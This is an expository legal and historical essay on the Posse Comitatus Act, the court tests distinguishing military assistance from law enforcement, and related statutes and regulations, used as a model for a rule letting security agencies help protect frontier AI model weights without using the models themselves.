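# The Posse Comitatus Act as a model for letting security agencies defend AI systems without using them

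## The 1878 law and the AI question it might answer

The Posse Comitatus Act, a US federal law passed in 1878, makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress has expressly allowed it. Later statutes let the armed forces provide the police with equipment, training and information. Together, these laws let the military help the police but not do the policing. A similar rule could be useful in AI, letting security agencies help defend a model but not use it. A company with a very capable AI model may be unable to keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing it without help from its own government's security agencies. In the United States, these would include the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, and Cyber Command, the military command for operations in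 computer networks. But the access their staff would need to defend a model may also let them use it.

A thief would want the model's weights, the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the files that hold them and enough computers can run the model without the developer's staff or consent. Running a model means giving it inputs to get outputs or, where it controls other software, actions. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the limit of what AI can do at the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If an agency came away from defending a frontier developer with its weights, or with a working login to the model, the agency could use the model for its own purposes, and the public might never find out.

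An assist-but-not-use rule would let a security agency help protect an AI model but bar the agency from running, copying, altering or directing the model for its own purposes. Lawyers and historians have written extensively about the Posse Comitatus Act, but rarely about whether such a rule could be based on it, so the comparison has to start from the Act itself.

### What the Act says

The Act is a single sentence of federal criminal law, section 1385 of title 18 (U.S. Code, 2023). It applies to anyone who "willfully uses any part of" the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force "as a posse comitatus or otherwise to execute the laws". The only exceptions are for situations in which the Constitution or a statute has "expressly authorized" that use. The penalty is a fine, up to two years in prison, or both. Lawyers have disputed several of these phrases, and a rule for AI would need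 a counterpart to each.

The word "willfully" in the Act excludes accidental violations. In *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), a case about troops in Los Angeles, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California read the word as requiring knowledge that the conduct was unlawful. It also held that officials who wrongly believed an exception covered them had still acted willfully. Those two holdings are a little hard to reconcile. However, the court was deciding whether to issue an injunction, and it acknowledged that some criminal cases call for a stricter reading of the word.

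"Uses" is the most important verb for the comparison. The Act limits what people do with troops, so a garrison does not break the law merely by being next door to a police station. The sentence's first word, "Whoever", covers the person who puts the soldiers to work, who may well be a civilian official.

"Posse comitatus" is Latin for "power of the county". It refers to the group of people a sheriff calls out to help suppress lawlessness, and is the source of the posse in Western films. Without the words "or otherwise" in the Act, an official could give soldiers the same work under another name.

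To "execute the laws" is to do the work of civilian law enforcement, such as arrests, searches or crowd control. The Act doesn't define the phrase, and *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained*, a guide from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute at New York University, counts this as one of the Act's two main sources of ambiguity. Soldiers are clearly executing the laws when they serve an arrest warrant, but not when they pile sandbags along a flooding river. Courts have had to develop their own tests for the many cases in between.

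The phrase "expressly authorized" was a compromise, as the District Court recounts. The House of Representatives wanted no exception for powers found in the Constitution, the Senate wanted one, and they agreed on an exception limited by the word "expressly." According to the Brennan Center, nothing in the Constitution expressly lets the president use the military to execute the law, so the constitutional exception has no effect and was probably included to save face. Presidents have still claimed implied powers. The exception also covers acts of Congress, and Nunn (2024), in *Limiting the Military's Role in Law Enforcement*, counts 26 statutes that authorize the military to execute the law in particular circumstances. The most important is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops to enforce the law in certain emergencies. Others are minor, such as one that protects owners'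 rights on guano islands. On the District Court's reading, at least, a president who wants an exception must find it in the existing text of a statute or the Constitution.

### Where it came from

Matthews (2006), in *The Posse Comitatus Act and the United States Army*, a history published by the Army's Combat Studies Institute, dates the posse in English law to 1411, when sheriffs could call on everyone over 15 to help keep order. In 1789 Congress gave federal marshals, who carry out the orders of federal courts, the power to command "all necessary assistance". The statute did not mention soldiers, but officials generally took it to include them.

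The doctrine was written down because of the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which obliged marshals to catch people who had escaped from slavery and let them summon bystanders to help. Matthews relates that in Pennsylvania, a crowd refused a marshal's summons and freed the captive. In Chicago in 1851, another marshal called out local police and state militia to hold a prisoner, paid them, and asked the Treasury to reimburse him. Attorney General Caleb Cushing had to advise whether the government owed the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2018 study *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters*, Cushing used this question to announce a much broader rule, that soldiers and marines belonged to the posse like everyone else in the district, even when they came as organized units under their own officers.

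Cushing issued the opinion in May 1854, the month in which the arrest of another fugitive, Anthony Burns, threw Boston into disorder. Almost 1,600 soldiers and police turned out to send Burns back to Virginia. The opinion let a marshal, a fairly minor official, call out federal troops without going through the president. Two years later, the government used it to justify using troops in the fighting over slavery in Kansas. Some members of Congress tried to stop that with a rider (an extra provision attached to a spending bill) on the Army's budget. The attempt failed, but Congress later used the same method to pass the 1878 law.

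After the Civil War, the federal government used the same doctrine for the opposite cause. During Reconstruction, which lasted until 1877, it remade the governments of the defeated South, and the Army protected newly freed Black citizens and the officials they had helped elect. Soldiers rode with marshals against the Ku Klux Klan. By Matthews's account, the Army had supported 200 posses in South Carolina alone by the autumn of 1871. For the 1876 presidential election, President Grant stationed troops near polling places in Florida, South Carolina and Louisiana so that former slaves could vote.

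That election depended on twenty disputed electoral votes, and the Republican, Rutherford Hayes, won by a single electoral vote. Democrats said that soldiers at the polls had frightened their voters away. Matthews thinks the facts show instead that the Army had kept the Klan from menacing Republicans. Protect Democracy's *The Dangers of Military Intervention in Civilian Law Enforcement* (2026), a history by an advocacy group generally wary of domestic deployments, also finds that troops in the South mostly supervised and safeguarded Black citizens' right to vote.

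In 1877 the Democratic-controlled House passed an Army spending bill with a rider against using troops to support either side in a state's political disputes. The Senate refused it, neither chamber would give way, and the session ended without funding for the Army. Soldiers went unpaid for months until a special session approved the money. That summer Hayes sent troops into several states during a major railroad strike. According to Protect Democracy, much of the public came to see them as a private security force for the railroads. This gained the rider a little support in the North and West.

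Representative William Kimmel of Maryland opened the next attempt in May 1878 with an argument that bears directly on the AI question. He told the House that marshals, tax collectors and other local officials had been asking generals for troops and getting them. A president could therefore appoint a compliant tax collector, have the collector ask for soldiers, provoke some resistance, and repeat this in one district after another until the whole Army was at the president's disposal. Kimmel was alarmed that each request would look proper by itself.

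J. Proctor Knott of Kentucky drafted the version that became law. The Army spending bill that carried it as a rider passed the House by 130 votes to 117 on May 18 and the Senate by 36 to 23 on June 6. The House approved the final text by 154 to 58 on June 15, and Hayes signed it three days later. Members were voting on the Army's whole budget, so these counts are at best a rough guide to what they thought of the rider. The 1878 text also forbade spending any of the bill's money on an unlawful use of troops, a clause that today's text lacks.

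The Act made the Army harder for a president to misuse, but it also took away much of the protection that Black voters in the South had against organized terror. The Brennan Center, which defends the Act's principle and wants Congress to strengthen it, writes that the lawmakers who wrote it meant to stop the Army from interfering while white supremacists set up Jim Crow, the system of segregation and disenfranchisement that lasted into the 1960s. The District Court called the Act "in many ways a referendum" on whether Black Americans would be able to vote in the South. Matthews adds that white Southerners had been content with the Army's police work when it returned fugitive slaves to them. A rule for AI would carry a similar risk, because a ban on using a powerful model would prevent good uses as well as bad ones.

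### Whom it covers now

The Act originally named only the Army. Congress added the Air Force in 1956, removed an exemption for Alaska in 1959, and added the Navy, the Marine Corps and the Space Force on December 27, 2021. Until the 2021 change, only Defense Department regulations held the Navy and the Marine Corps to the same restriction. The Act still does not cover the Coast Guard, because Congress has expressly given it law enforcement powers.

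National Guard units belong to the states and territories and normally answer to a governor. While they do, the Act does not apply to them. It applies once the president calls them into federal service, or "federalizes" them. According to Nunn, this gap exists because the drafters wanted to restrain a president's power to turn soldiers on Americans and worried less about local use of the militia.

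The Act's list of services includes no intelligence agency. Even a listed service could run a company's AI model to plan a military campaign or sift intercepted foreign messages without violating the Act, because neither is executing the laws. As written, then, the Act would do very little to keep a security agency from using a model it had come in to protect, though a rule for AI systems might borrow its design.

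### The question for AI

A few parts of that design could perhaps be copied. The Act prohibits a use of troops without banning their presence, which suits a situation where security agencies have to be on site to defend AI systems. It makes individuals criminally liable. It leaves exceptions to the legislature, and companion statutes specify what help is allowed, so a commander who wants to lend the police a truck does not have to guess.

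There are at least two reasons to doubt that copying them would be enough. First, Nunn argues that norms and historical practice protect the principle behind the Act more than its wording does, and a new rule for AI would have no such practice behind it. Second, the kind of help is different. An army that lends the police a truck gains no power of arrest, and soldiers who make arrests do it in uniform, usually in front of witnesses. A security engineer with enough access to repair the servers that hold a model's weights may also have enough access to copy them, and copying leaves the original in place. The question is therefore which features of the 1878 line have made it work, to the extent that it has, and whether they would still work when the agency is protecting a file that it could also run.

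## How courts tell helping from enforcing

Judges have interpreted the phrase "execute the laws" mostly in trials for crimes other than violating the Act, often drug smuggling. The defendants argued that the case against them should fail because the military had helped to catch them. Judges then had to decide how much soldiers could help the police before they were enforcing the law themselves. They have used three tests, all of which go back to a single episode in South Dakota.

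### The Wounded Knee trials

On the evening of February 27, 1973, at least a hundred members and supporters of the American Indian Movement arrived in more than thirty cars at the trading post in Wounded Knee, a village on the Pine Ridge Reservation. They looted the post and held some residents hostage for three or four days, as Judge Warren Urbom recounts in *United States v. Jaramillo* (1974). FBI agents, US marshals and reservation police blocked the roads out, the occupiers set up their own roadblocks, and the two sides sometimes shot at each other. The occupation lasted 71 days, according to Judge Nichol in *United States v. Banks*, the trial of two of its leaders.

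The president never ordered troops in, but a few Army officers came. Urbom's summary of the evidence, which Judge Bruce VanSickle (1976) reprinted in *United States v. McArthur*, describes what they did. Colonel Volney Warner, chief of staff of the 82nd Airborne Division, arrived on March 3 to advise the Defense Department on whether to send soldiers, and repeatedly advised against it. He also persuaded Justice Department officials to replace a shoot-to-kill policy with shoot-to-wound. When they asked for armored personnel carriers, he recommended the loan on condition that law enforcement officers use them only defensively and, in daylight, move them no more than 100 meters. A second colonel kept track of supplies. National Guard mechanics serviced the carriers, and a Guard crew flew at least one reconnaissance mission. Only civilian officials gave orders to the law enforcement officers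 at the roadblocks.

The government charged people it caught heading for the village with trying to obstruct law enforcement officers during a civil disorder. To convict them, prosecutors had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that an officer was "lawfully engaged in the lawful performance of his official duties". The defendants argued that the officers had used the Army illegally and so were not acting lawfully. Three judges considered essentially the same evidence of military help and reached different results.

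Judge Urbom acquitted two men. He saw nothing wrong with the loan of equipment, because the Economy Act of 1932 lets one government department order supplies from another. But he thought the Posse Comitatus Act restricted the use of military personnel, including the colonels, mechanics and air crew. If that use "pervaded" the work of the marshals and agents, they were not acting lawfully. He acquitted because he had a reasonable doubt about this, but he did not find that anyone had broken the Act.

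In *United States v. Red Feather* (1975), Judge Andrew Bogue had to rule before trial on which evidence the defendants could present. He concluded from the debates of 1878 that Congress had meant to stop the "direct active use" of troops, even a single soldier, and had never discussed supplies. He classed soldiers' role as active when they arrest people, seize evidence, search a person or a building, investigate a crime, interview witnesses, or hunt for a suspect or an escaped prisoner. He classed it as passive when they observe in order to report whether troops are needed, draw up contingency plans, advise on tactics or logistics, deliver and maintain equipment, train the police to use it, or fly photographic reconnaissance. All the help described in the earlier Wounded Knee transcripts was passive, so Bogue kept evidence of that kind out of the trial.

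VanSickle, who took over the same defendants when their cases moved to North Dakota, thought Urbom's standard too vague and Bogue's so mechanical that it would "crumble at the edges" in borderline cases. He went back to the verb "execute", which he thought implied an authoritarian act. He decided that Congress feared military power that was "regulatory, proscriptive or compulsory in nature" and that citizens were subject to, now or in the future.

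The decisive fact for VanSickle was who gave the orders. Warner testified that he had a vote in final policy decisions, but VanSickle found that the rest of the testimony did not support this. A marshal at a checkpoint received the shoot-to-wound order from a superior in the marshals' service. VanSickle wrote that the Justice Department had borrowed the colonel "as a vehicle might be borrowed". He convicted six defendants, though he later vacated one of the convictions on a procedural point, and acquitted four because the evidence of their intent was equivocal.

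A divided Eighth Circuit upheld the five remaining convictions in *United States v. M Red Feather* (1976). Judge Gerald Heaney dissented, preferring Urbom's standard. As Heaney read it, unless the president has authorized them, soldiers at the scene of a disorder break the law whenever they influence the officers' decisions or service the equipment on loan.

This disagreement over Colonel Warner would come up again with AI. Suppose an NSA engineer advises a developer on how to protect its model weights, and the developer always takes the advice. The engineer is only helping under VanSickle's reasoning, so long as the developer's own staff make the decisions and give the commands, but under Heaney's, advice with that much influence goes too far. A rule for AI would probably have to follow VanSickle, because advice is useless if it isn't allowed to affect what the developer does.

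### What the words mean

We will call Bogue's test the active-use test, Urbom's the pervasion test and VanSickle's the compulsion test. In the active-use test, "direct" means that soldiers enforce the law themselves rather than supply the people who do, and Bogue's lists show what counts as "active".

"Pervade" is the loosest of the terms. It ordinarily means to spread through the whole of something, and judges have added little to that definition. In practice, they have looked at how much of the civilians' work depended on what the military did.

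The compulsion test has the most exact vocabulary because Judge Barrington Parker defined its terms in *United States v. Yunis* (1988). He wrote that a regulatory power controls or directs, a proscriptive power prohibits or condemns, and a compulsory power exerts some coercive force. Some later statements of the test, including the Congressional Research Service's, use "prescriptive" where VanSickle wrote "proscriptive". To prescribe is to lay down what people must do, which is nearly the opposite of forbidding, but none of the decisions below depended on the difference.

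The Defense Department put the wording of VanSickle, a trial judge, into its regulations for the armed forces in the 1980s. The other two tests remained in use. In *United States v. Khan*, Judge O'Scannlain (1994), writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treated all three tests as alternatives. Military help that meets any one of them is no longer indirect, even if it clearly doesn't meet the other two.

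### Ships, planes and a drug purchase

Fawaz Yunis took part in the 1985 hijacking of a Jordanian airliner in Beirut. Two years later, undercover FBI agents lured him onto a yacht in the eastern Mediterranean with the promise of a drug deal and arrested him in international waters. The Navy gave the agents their location, took Yunis by launch to a munitions ship, housed and fed him there for several days, treated his seasickness, and flew him from an aircraft carrier to the United States.

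Parker found no violation, because the FBI ran the operation and its agents kept custody of Yunis throughout. A prisoner on a warship at sea can hardly leave, whoever has formal custody, so Parker was plainly asking who had authority over Yunis rather than who physically confined him. On appeal, in *U.S. v. Yunis* (1991), Judge Abner Mikva agreed that the Navy's role met none of the three tests. The appeals court also ruled against Yunis because the Act did not then name the Navy, and because even a proven violation would not have entitled him to have the charges dismissed.

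Judge Johnson's opinion in *United States v. Hartley* (1986) describes a case in which the Air Force helped Customs by giving it information. In May 1985, a Customs agent sat at one of the nine radar screens on an Air Force radar plane during a training flight. An Air Force captain noticed an unidentified aircraft heading for the US coast and pointed it out to the agent, who radioed colleagues. Customs planes went up to intercept it, and agents on the ground found marijuana where it had landed, on an unfinished highway in Louisiana. The Air Force commander once moved the radar plane's orbit north so that the agent could keep watching, but refused a similar request at another point in the flight.

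In *Hartley*, the Fifth Circuit noted that military personnel had taken no direct part in the interception or the arrests and had passed on only what they saw during their own mission. But the court decided only that the trial court did not have to exclude the evidence, so the case is weaker authority on what counts as enforcement than later summaries might suggest.

*Khan* involved more force. In July 1991 a Coast Guard detachment aboard two Navy ships stopped the *Lucky Star*, which was carrying 70 tons of hashish. The Navy also tracked the vessel, flew reconnaissance and helped to intercept it, and some of its sailors went aboard. O'Scannlain held that this was backup, because the sailors acted under Coast Guard command and the trial court had found that only the Coast Guard searched the ship and arrested the crew. Yet he wrote in his opening account that Navy personnel boarded and searched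 alongside the Coast Guard. If the trial court had found this, the case would have been much harder, because a search is the clearest example of direct participation.

In *United States v. Joe Bacon* (1988), the Eleventh Circuit reviewed the undercover work of Dwight Perkins, an active-duty Army narcotics investigator. Perkins worked with a Georgia sheriff's department near Fort Stewart and bought cocaine from Bacon, on one occasion $1,800 worth. The Army paid for some of the purchases. Perkins handed the drugs to the civilian investigators and testified at Bacon's trial. The court found no violation of the Act because his work had not pervaded the civilians' activities or subjected the public to the regulatory exercise of military power.

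The court did not apply the active-use test, which Perkins's work would probably have failed because "investigation of crime" is on Bogue's active list. Bogue had also contrasted passive help with the undercover work of three marines in *United States v. Ruby Davidson Walden and William Luther Walden*, a 1974 appeal, and cited the marines' work as a violation. The comparison is imperfect because a Navy regulation, not the Act itself, restricted marines at the time, but Perkins does not seem to have done anything the marines had not. The cocaine in Georgia was reaching soldiers as well as civilians, which might have given the Army its own reason to investigate, but the court did not base its decision on that.

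### A naval investigator's scan of Washington State

The decision closest to the AI question is Judge Morgan Christen's (2015) opinion in *United States v. Michael Dreyer*, which involves software. In 2010 Steve Logan, a civilian special agent of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS), and two other agents began looking for people who shared child sexual abuse images online. Logan worked in Georgia and used RoundUp, a program built for a task force of federal, state and local police.

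RoundUp searches peer-to-peer networks, on which people let strangers copy files from their computers. It compares the files' hash values, not the pictures themselves, with a database of the hash values of known illegal images. A hash value is a short code that identifies a file and stays the same unless someone alters the file.

In 2011 NCIS agents in Washington State asked Logan to search there. He used RoundUp to search the whole state on the Gnutella network. The program could limit a search by location but not by military status. It flagged a computer that had shared several known files, and Logan downloaded two images and a video to check them. He then requested a subpoena for the subscriber's name, writing that the area's large military presence made a military suspect likely. Comcast, the internet provider, identified the subscriber as Michael Dreyer of Algona.

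Logan learned from a background check that Dreyer had no current military connection. He still wrote a report on the investigation and sent it to an NCIS agent in Washington, who gave it to the Algona police. The police used the report to get a warrant, searched Dreyer's home, seized his computer and arrested him. A later federal search of the computer found 21 videos and more than 1,300 images. A jury convicted Dreyer, and the judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

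On appeal, the government argued that the restriction did not cover NCIS because it is a civilian agency. Technically, the court was applying a 1981 statute and the Defense Department policies made under it, which place much the same limits on the Navy as the Act and which it called "PCA-like restrictions". The court disagreed with the government, reasoning that these restrictions guard against the use of the military's strength and authority, and that a civilian NCIS agent carries that authority. NCIS reported to the Navy, and members of the public could not tell its civilian agents from its military ones.

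The government also argued that NCIS had only passed information to the police, much as the Air Force did in *Hartley*. Christen disagreed. Logan and his colleagues had started the investigation themselves, and their report was the basis for the warrant that produced everything else, so their work had pervaded that of the police. Logan had also testified that he was conducting an active investigation rather than surveillance, which he described as watching. Defense Department policy prohibited using military personnel as investigators, which it classed as direct help. The Navy could not claim a military purpose either, because Logan had knowingly searched civilians' computers across a whole state. The court said that a search limited to the area around a remote base might have been different.

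Dreyer had opened these files to anyone on the network, so under the Ninth Circuit's precedents Logan's access to them was not a search for constitutional purposes. A police officer could have lawfully run the same program on the same day. The violation depended entirely on who ran it. An assist-but-not-use rule would also have to depend on who is acting, because a security agency might do with a model only what the developer does with it every day.

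The court still let the prosecution keep the evidence. In 2014, a three-judge panel had ruled that Logan broke the restrictions and, by two votes to one, that the trial court should have suppressed what he found. The eleven judges who reheard the case rejected suppression. Because suppression can set guilty people free, Christen wrote, courts treat it as a last resort and seldom use it when only a statute was violated. Under a 1986 Ninth Circuit precedent, they would exclude evidence for this kind of violation only once there was a demonstrated need to deter more of it, for example after "widespread and repeated violations".

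Christen attributed Logan's conduct to confusion within the institution. The Defense Department had withdrawn its regulations on the subject in 1993 and did not reissue them until 2013, although its internal policies stayed in force. Logan said NCIS headquarters had cleared the operation. The government told the judges that the military was already changing its practices, and the judges gave the military the chance to correct itself.

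That was generous, because Logan had testified in another case, after the panel's ruling, that NCIS had placed "absolutely no" restrictions on him as a result. The operation had involved at least three agents and had run for 19 months by the time of Dreyer's trial. Three of the eleven judges would have gone further for the government and held that courts may never suppress evidence for such violations unless Congress says so. Two of them, Barry Silverman and Consuelo Callahan, thought Logan had not broken the rules, because his help was indirect and had a military purpose.

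### How predictable the tests are

In almost all of these decisions, the amount of help made little difference. The Navy lent the FBI two warships and a plane to bring back one prisoner, and no judge objected, but when Logan used one program from a desk in Georgia, the court found a violation. Judges mostly asked who exercised the government's power over civilians, by ordering, searching or arresting them or, in Dreyer's case, by choosing them as suspects. That is encouraging for anyone drafting a rule for AI, because defending a model against a foreign intelligence service may take a lot of help.

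However, the three tests sometimes give different results. The table shows the result of each test for each set of facts. Results in italics are inferences, because the court did not apply that test.

| Case | Direct active use? | Pervades civilian work? | Regulatory, proscriptive or compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wounded Knee | No (Bogue) | Reasonable doubt (Urbom) | No (VanSickle) |
| *Yunis* | No | No | No |
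| *Hartley* | No | *Probably not* | *Probably not* |
| *Khan* | No | No | No |
| *Bacon* | *Probably yes* | No | No |
| *Dreyer* | Yes | Yes | *Probably not* |

Under every version of the tests, the military may provide transport, housing and logistical support, but a soldier may not arrest a civilian. Influential advice, undercover work and searches of data are harder to classify. Going by *Bacon*, an Army investigator who buys cocaine from a civilian is within the law in the Eleventh Circuit. The same purchase would probably be a violation in the Ninth Circuit, where meeting any one test is enough for a violation. Judges can also disagree when they apply a single test to the same record, as Silverman and Callahan did with Christen. A military lawyer could predict most of these outcomes, but not those of the disputed cases, where a prediction would be most useful.

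The compulsion test would be the least useful for AI. Logan's scan compelled nobody, and the police did all the coercing later. An agency that quietly ran a developer's model to sort intercepted messages would likewise give no orders to civilians, so the test would not cover it. Bogue's approach would work better, since one can list the acts that count as operating a model much as he listed the acts that count as policing.

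In *Dreyer*, RoundUp had no setting that would have kept Logan within the Navy's jurisdiction, so he went outside it just by running the program statewide. A program that searches all of a developer's servers for intruders could likewise give its operator far more access than the defense requires.

In 1981, well before most of these rulings, the Senate Armed Services Committee complained that court decisions had "failed to outline uniformly the precise limits of permissible indirect assistance" (quoted in Parker). That year Congress listed some permitted kinds of help in a statute and told the Secretary of Defense to issue regulations barring direct participation in searches, seizures and arrests.

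## What help the military may give the police

Congress passed the 1981 statute mainly so that the armed forces would give the police more help. The Wounded Knee trials had left it unclear whether the military could share technical advice or the results of reconnaissance flights with the police, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some commanders were refusing to give help that would have been lawful, according to *New Laws and Insights Encircle the Posse Comitatus Act*, a law journal article.

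Drug smuggling made this caution a bigger problem. The Coast Guard had old equipment and too few people, and U.S. Naval Institute Proceedings' *Navy Narcs* (1984) calls adding the Navy's forces the obvious solution. In a June 1981 report, a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives wrote that the new law should cure the military's "reluctance to act". It also wanted military personnel to be able to operate and maintain equipment the military had lent to drug agencies. Congress's auditors reported in GAO's *Military Cooperation With Civilian Law Enforcement Agencies* (1983) that by July 1983 the Defense Department's policy was to cooperate with the police "to the maximum extent practicable".

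### What the statute permits

The 1981 provisions and later additions now form chapter 15 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Military Support for Civilian Law Enforcement Agencies* (2023). The Secretary of Defense "may" provide help under most of the chapter's sections, so the police have no right to that help.

| Section | What the military may provide | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 271 | Information from normal training and operations | It may be relevant to a violation of federal or state law |
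| 272 | Equipment, supplies, bases and research facilities | The police use them for law enforcement |
| 273 | Training on equipment, and expert advice | Only the chapter's general limits |
| 274 | Staff to maintain or operate equipment | For operating it, a listed purpose or no direct participation |
| 279 | Navy ships that carry Coast Guard officers | The ship is in a drug-smuggling area at sea |
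| 281 | Purchases of equipment through the Defense Department | The state pays in advance |
| 282, 283 | Help with weapons of mass destruction and bombings | The Attorney General asks for it |
| 284 | Broad support against drugs and cross-border organized crime | A responsible official asks for it |

Section 271 covers cases like *Hartley*, in which an Air Force captain passed on something noticed during a training flight. In 1988 Congress went further and told the armed forces to consider, as far as practicable, what information the police need when planning training and operations. That comes fairly close to letting the police choose where the planes fly. The Defense Department's rules therefore forbid missions whose primary purpose is to aid the police, though police officers may ride along on routine training flights to collect information. For drugs and organized crime, however, § 284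 lets the Secretary of Defense plan "otherwise valid" training or operations for the purpose of helping the police.

Under Section 274, the most detailed provision, military personnel may operate equipment to track ships and aircraft or fly reconnaissance at the request of the head of a federal agency that enforces drug, immigration, customs or terrorism laws. They may follow a vehicle up to 25 miles inside the border if they first detected it outside the border. They may also intercept a boat or plane outside the country's land area and direct it to a place that civilian officials have chosen. Directing people is what Judge Parker called a regulatory power, so these interceptions might fail the compulsion test if Congress had not expressly allowed them.

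Congress also kept Navy sailors out of policing through Section 279, added in 1986, which puts Coast Guard members with powers of search and arrest aboard Navy vessels in drug-smuggling areas. It sets aside at least 500 of them a year for this duty. The Navy supplies the ship, and the Coast Guard members make any arrests. An AI developer could copy this by having its own employee do whatever an agency's engineers needed done to the model.

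The broadest section is 284, which began as a temporary authority in 1990. Congress extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016. It covers roads, fences and lighting on smuggling routes, computer networks that link the police with the military, interpreters, intelligence analysts, and reconnaissance from the air or the ground. In 2023 Congress added planning services. Section 280 requires yearly briefings for the police of every state on the help the military offers, with a list of suitable equipment and a toll-free telephone line.

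### The limits

The chapter's main restriction, § 275, requires the Secretary to write rules that keep members of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps who help the police from "direct participation" in searches, seizures, arrests and similar activities, unless another law authorizes it. The 2023 edition of the code does not list the Space Force in § 275, although Congress added it to the Posse Comitatus Act in 2021. The original § 275 also listed the interdiction of ships and aircraft, but Congress removed those words in 1988.

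Section 276 bars help that would harm military preparedness, and § 277 generally requires the police to reimburse the Defense Department. For help against drugs and organized crime, the Secretary of Defense may accept short-term harm to preparedness if the help seems important enough, and § 277 does not apply. In other cases, the Secretary may waive payment if the help was part of normal training or operations, or benefited the troops about as much as training would have.

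The rules that § 275 calls for are in Instruction 3025.21, the Department of Defense's *Defense Support of Civilian Law Enforcement Agencies* (2013). Its list of forbidden acts is much longer than the statute's. Military personnel may not:

- stop a vehicle, ship or aircraft;
- search, seize, arrest, or stop and frisk;
- question witnesses or suspects;
- use or threaten force, except to defend themselves or others nearby;
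- collect evidence, control crowds or traffic, or staff checkpoints;
- follow or watch people, or work as investigators, informants or undercover agents;
- test evidence taken from a suspect, unless the case has a military connection or the suspect consented.

The Instruction permits expert advice, as well as training that is not "large-scale or elaborate". Soldiers may operate or repair equipment for the police where a confrontation with civilians is unlikely and using anyone else would be impractical. They may also give any other approved help that does not subject civilians to "regulatory, prescriptive, proscriptive, or compulsory" power. Versions of the compulsion test differ over whether to use "prescriptive" or "proscriptive", and the department included both, so its lawyers don't have to choose.

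The department separately lists the direct enforcement it considers lawful because of a military purpose, an emergency or another statute. In 2019 it added to this list work by its criminal investigators on internet crimes against children, provided the crime has a military connection. Logan's search in *Dreyer* had no such connection.

The lists do not apply to counternarcotics work, or to Defense Department intelligence agencies giving the police intelligence assistance under a separate executive order. An AI company is not a police force, so neither chapter 15 nor the Instruction would govern most help to a developer. But a drafter who copied the Instruction would need to leave out the intelligence exemption, because the NSA is one of the exempt agencies.

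Until 2018, similar rules also appeared in the Code of Federal Regulations, the government's published collection of binding rules. The Department of Defense removed them through a notice with the same title as the Instruction, *Defense Support of Civilian Law Enforcement Agencies* (2018), because it considered them internal policy. It also deemed public comment on the removal unnecessary. The Instruction is still public, but the department can probably now change the lists without asking anyone outside the government.

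### One request from start to finish

In February 2020 the Department of Homeland Security asked for military help with 26 duties at the Mexican border. The help would support its border agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), during the next fiscal year. *Military Support for Customs and Border Protection Along the Southern Border* (2021), an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), describes much of what happened next. OLC is the Justice Department office whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding.

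A request normally has to come from a civilian agency, and under the Instruction usually from its head. A local border official cannot borrow a radar crew from the nearest base. The agency's leaders therefore have the first chance to refuse, because they can decide not to ask.

Defense officials then judge the request on six criteria: legality, lethality, risk to the troops, cost, appropriateness and readiness (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2025). A request can fail on any of them. Under the Instruction, lower-level officials who recommend refusal generally still have to send the request up to someone who can approve it.

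In June 2020 the Defense Department approved 22 of the duties, such as transport and a crisis-response force, but held back the other four because of legal doubts. For each of the four, OLC's lawyers had to decide whether a statute expressly authorized it and, if none did, whether it passed all three of the courts' tests. They could have blocked any of them, but in January 2021 they cleared all four.

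Even a lawful request needs approval from an authorized official. The Secretary of Defense decides on requests for direct help to the police, for forces that could use lethal weapons, and for help from Defense Department intelligence agencies. The heads of the military departments may approve training, advice and repairs. Any of these officials can refuse a request for policy reasons.

The plan was for federalized National Guard members to do the work under CBP supervisors, after both groups had been trained in what the soldiers were allowed to do. Soldiers who noticed something suspicious would tell CBP and take no part in what followed. If a supervisor asked a soldier to do more than was allowed, the soldier or the soldier's commander would be responsible for refusing.

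The last step is payment. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Defense Department counts overtime, travel, supplies and fuel among the costs it can recover, but may treat regular pay as its own expense. The civilian agency can decide that the help is too expensive if the Secretary refuses to waive reimbursement. When the Secretary does waive it, the money may come from other defense spending, because Congress gives the department no separate budget for such support.

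That makes at least six points at which somebody could refuse, probably more than most secret arrangements with an AI company would have. But everyone who can refuse works for the executive branch, and almost all of them answer to the president. No judge or outside body has to agree. An agency can also reword its request after an objection, as happened in 2025.

### Opening a trunk without "searching" it

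The four delayed duties show how much "limited assistance" can cover. In the first, soldiers would open the doors, trunks and hoods of empty, unlocked vehicles arriving by train in a closed rail yard, so that CBP officers could inspect them. The owners would have signed waivers. In the second, soldiers would check that the seals on cargo trucks and containers were unbroken. In the other two, they would watch screens at border crossings and checkpoints and alert CBP officers when the agency's computers flagged a license plate or other concern.

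OLC accepted that opening a closed vehicle is probably a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, but concluded that § 275 does not forbid this kind of search. It relied on its 1991 opinion about infrared sensors on military aircraft. Under that opinion, a search counted as direct participation "at most" when it involved physical contact with civilians or their property, and "perhaps only" when the contact was likely to cause a confrontation. The soldiers would touch the cars only briefly, and nobody would be inside.

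OLC applied the catch-all clause in § 274 to the screens. The clause lets military personnel operate equipment for purposes the section does not list, provided they do not participate directly in a law enforcement operation. OLC treated watching a CBP display as operating equipment. The Instruction forbids "surveillance" of individuals and vehicles, but OLC read this to mean tracking particular targets. It argued that a broader reading would also forbid the traffic monitoring that the Instruction expressly allows.

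The argument about traffic monitoring is good, but OLC's reading of "search" is harder to accept, because the word then covers only searches that already count as direct law enforcement. An officer who consults the list to find out what counts as direct law enforcement learns very little. In *United States v. Johnson* (2005), the Fourth Circuit reasoned more simply that a blood test is a Fourth Amendment search and therefore a law enforcement activity. OLC distinguished that case because the military tester, unlike the soldiers in the rail yard, had produced evidence and might have had to testify about it.

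It is stranger that a soldier may open someone's trunk, which probably is a search under the Fourth Amendment, when Logan's scan in *Dreyer* broke the rules without being a search. OLC's explanation, which is consistent with most of the earlier cases, is that Logan led an investigation, while the soldiers would only be assisting one.

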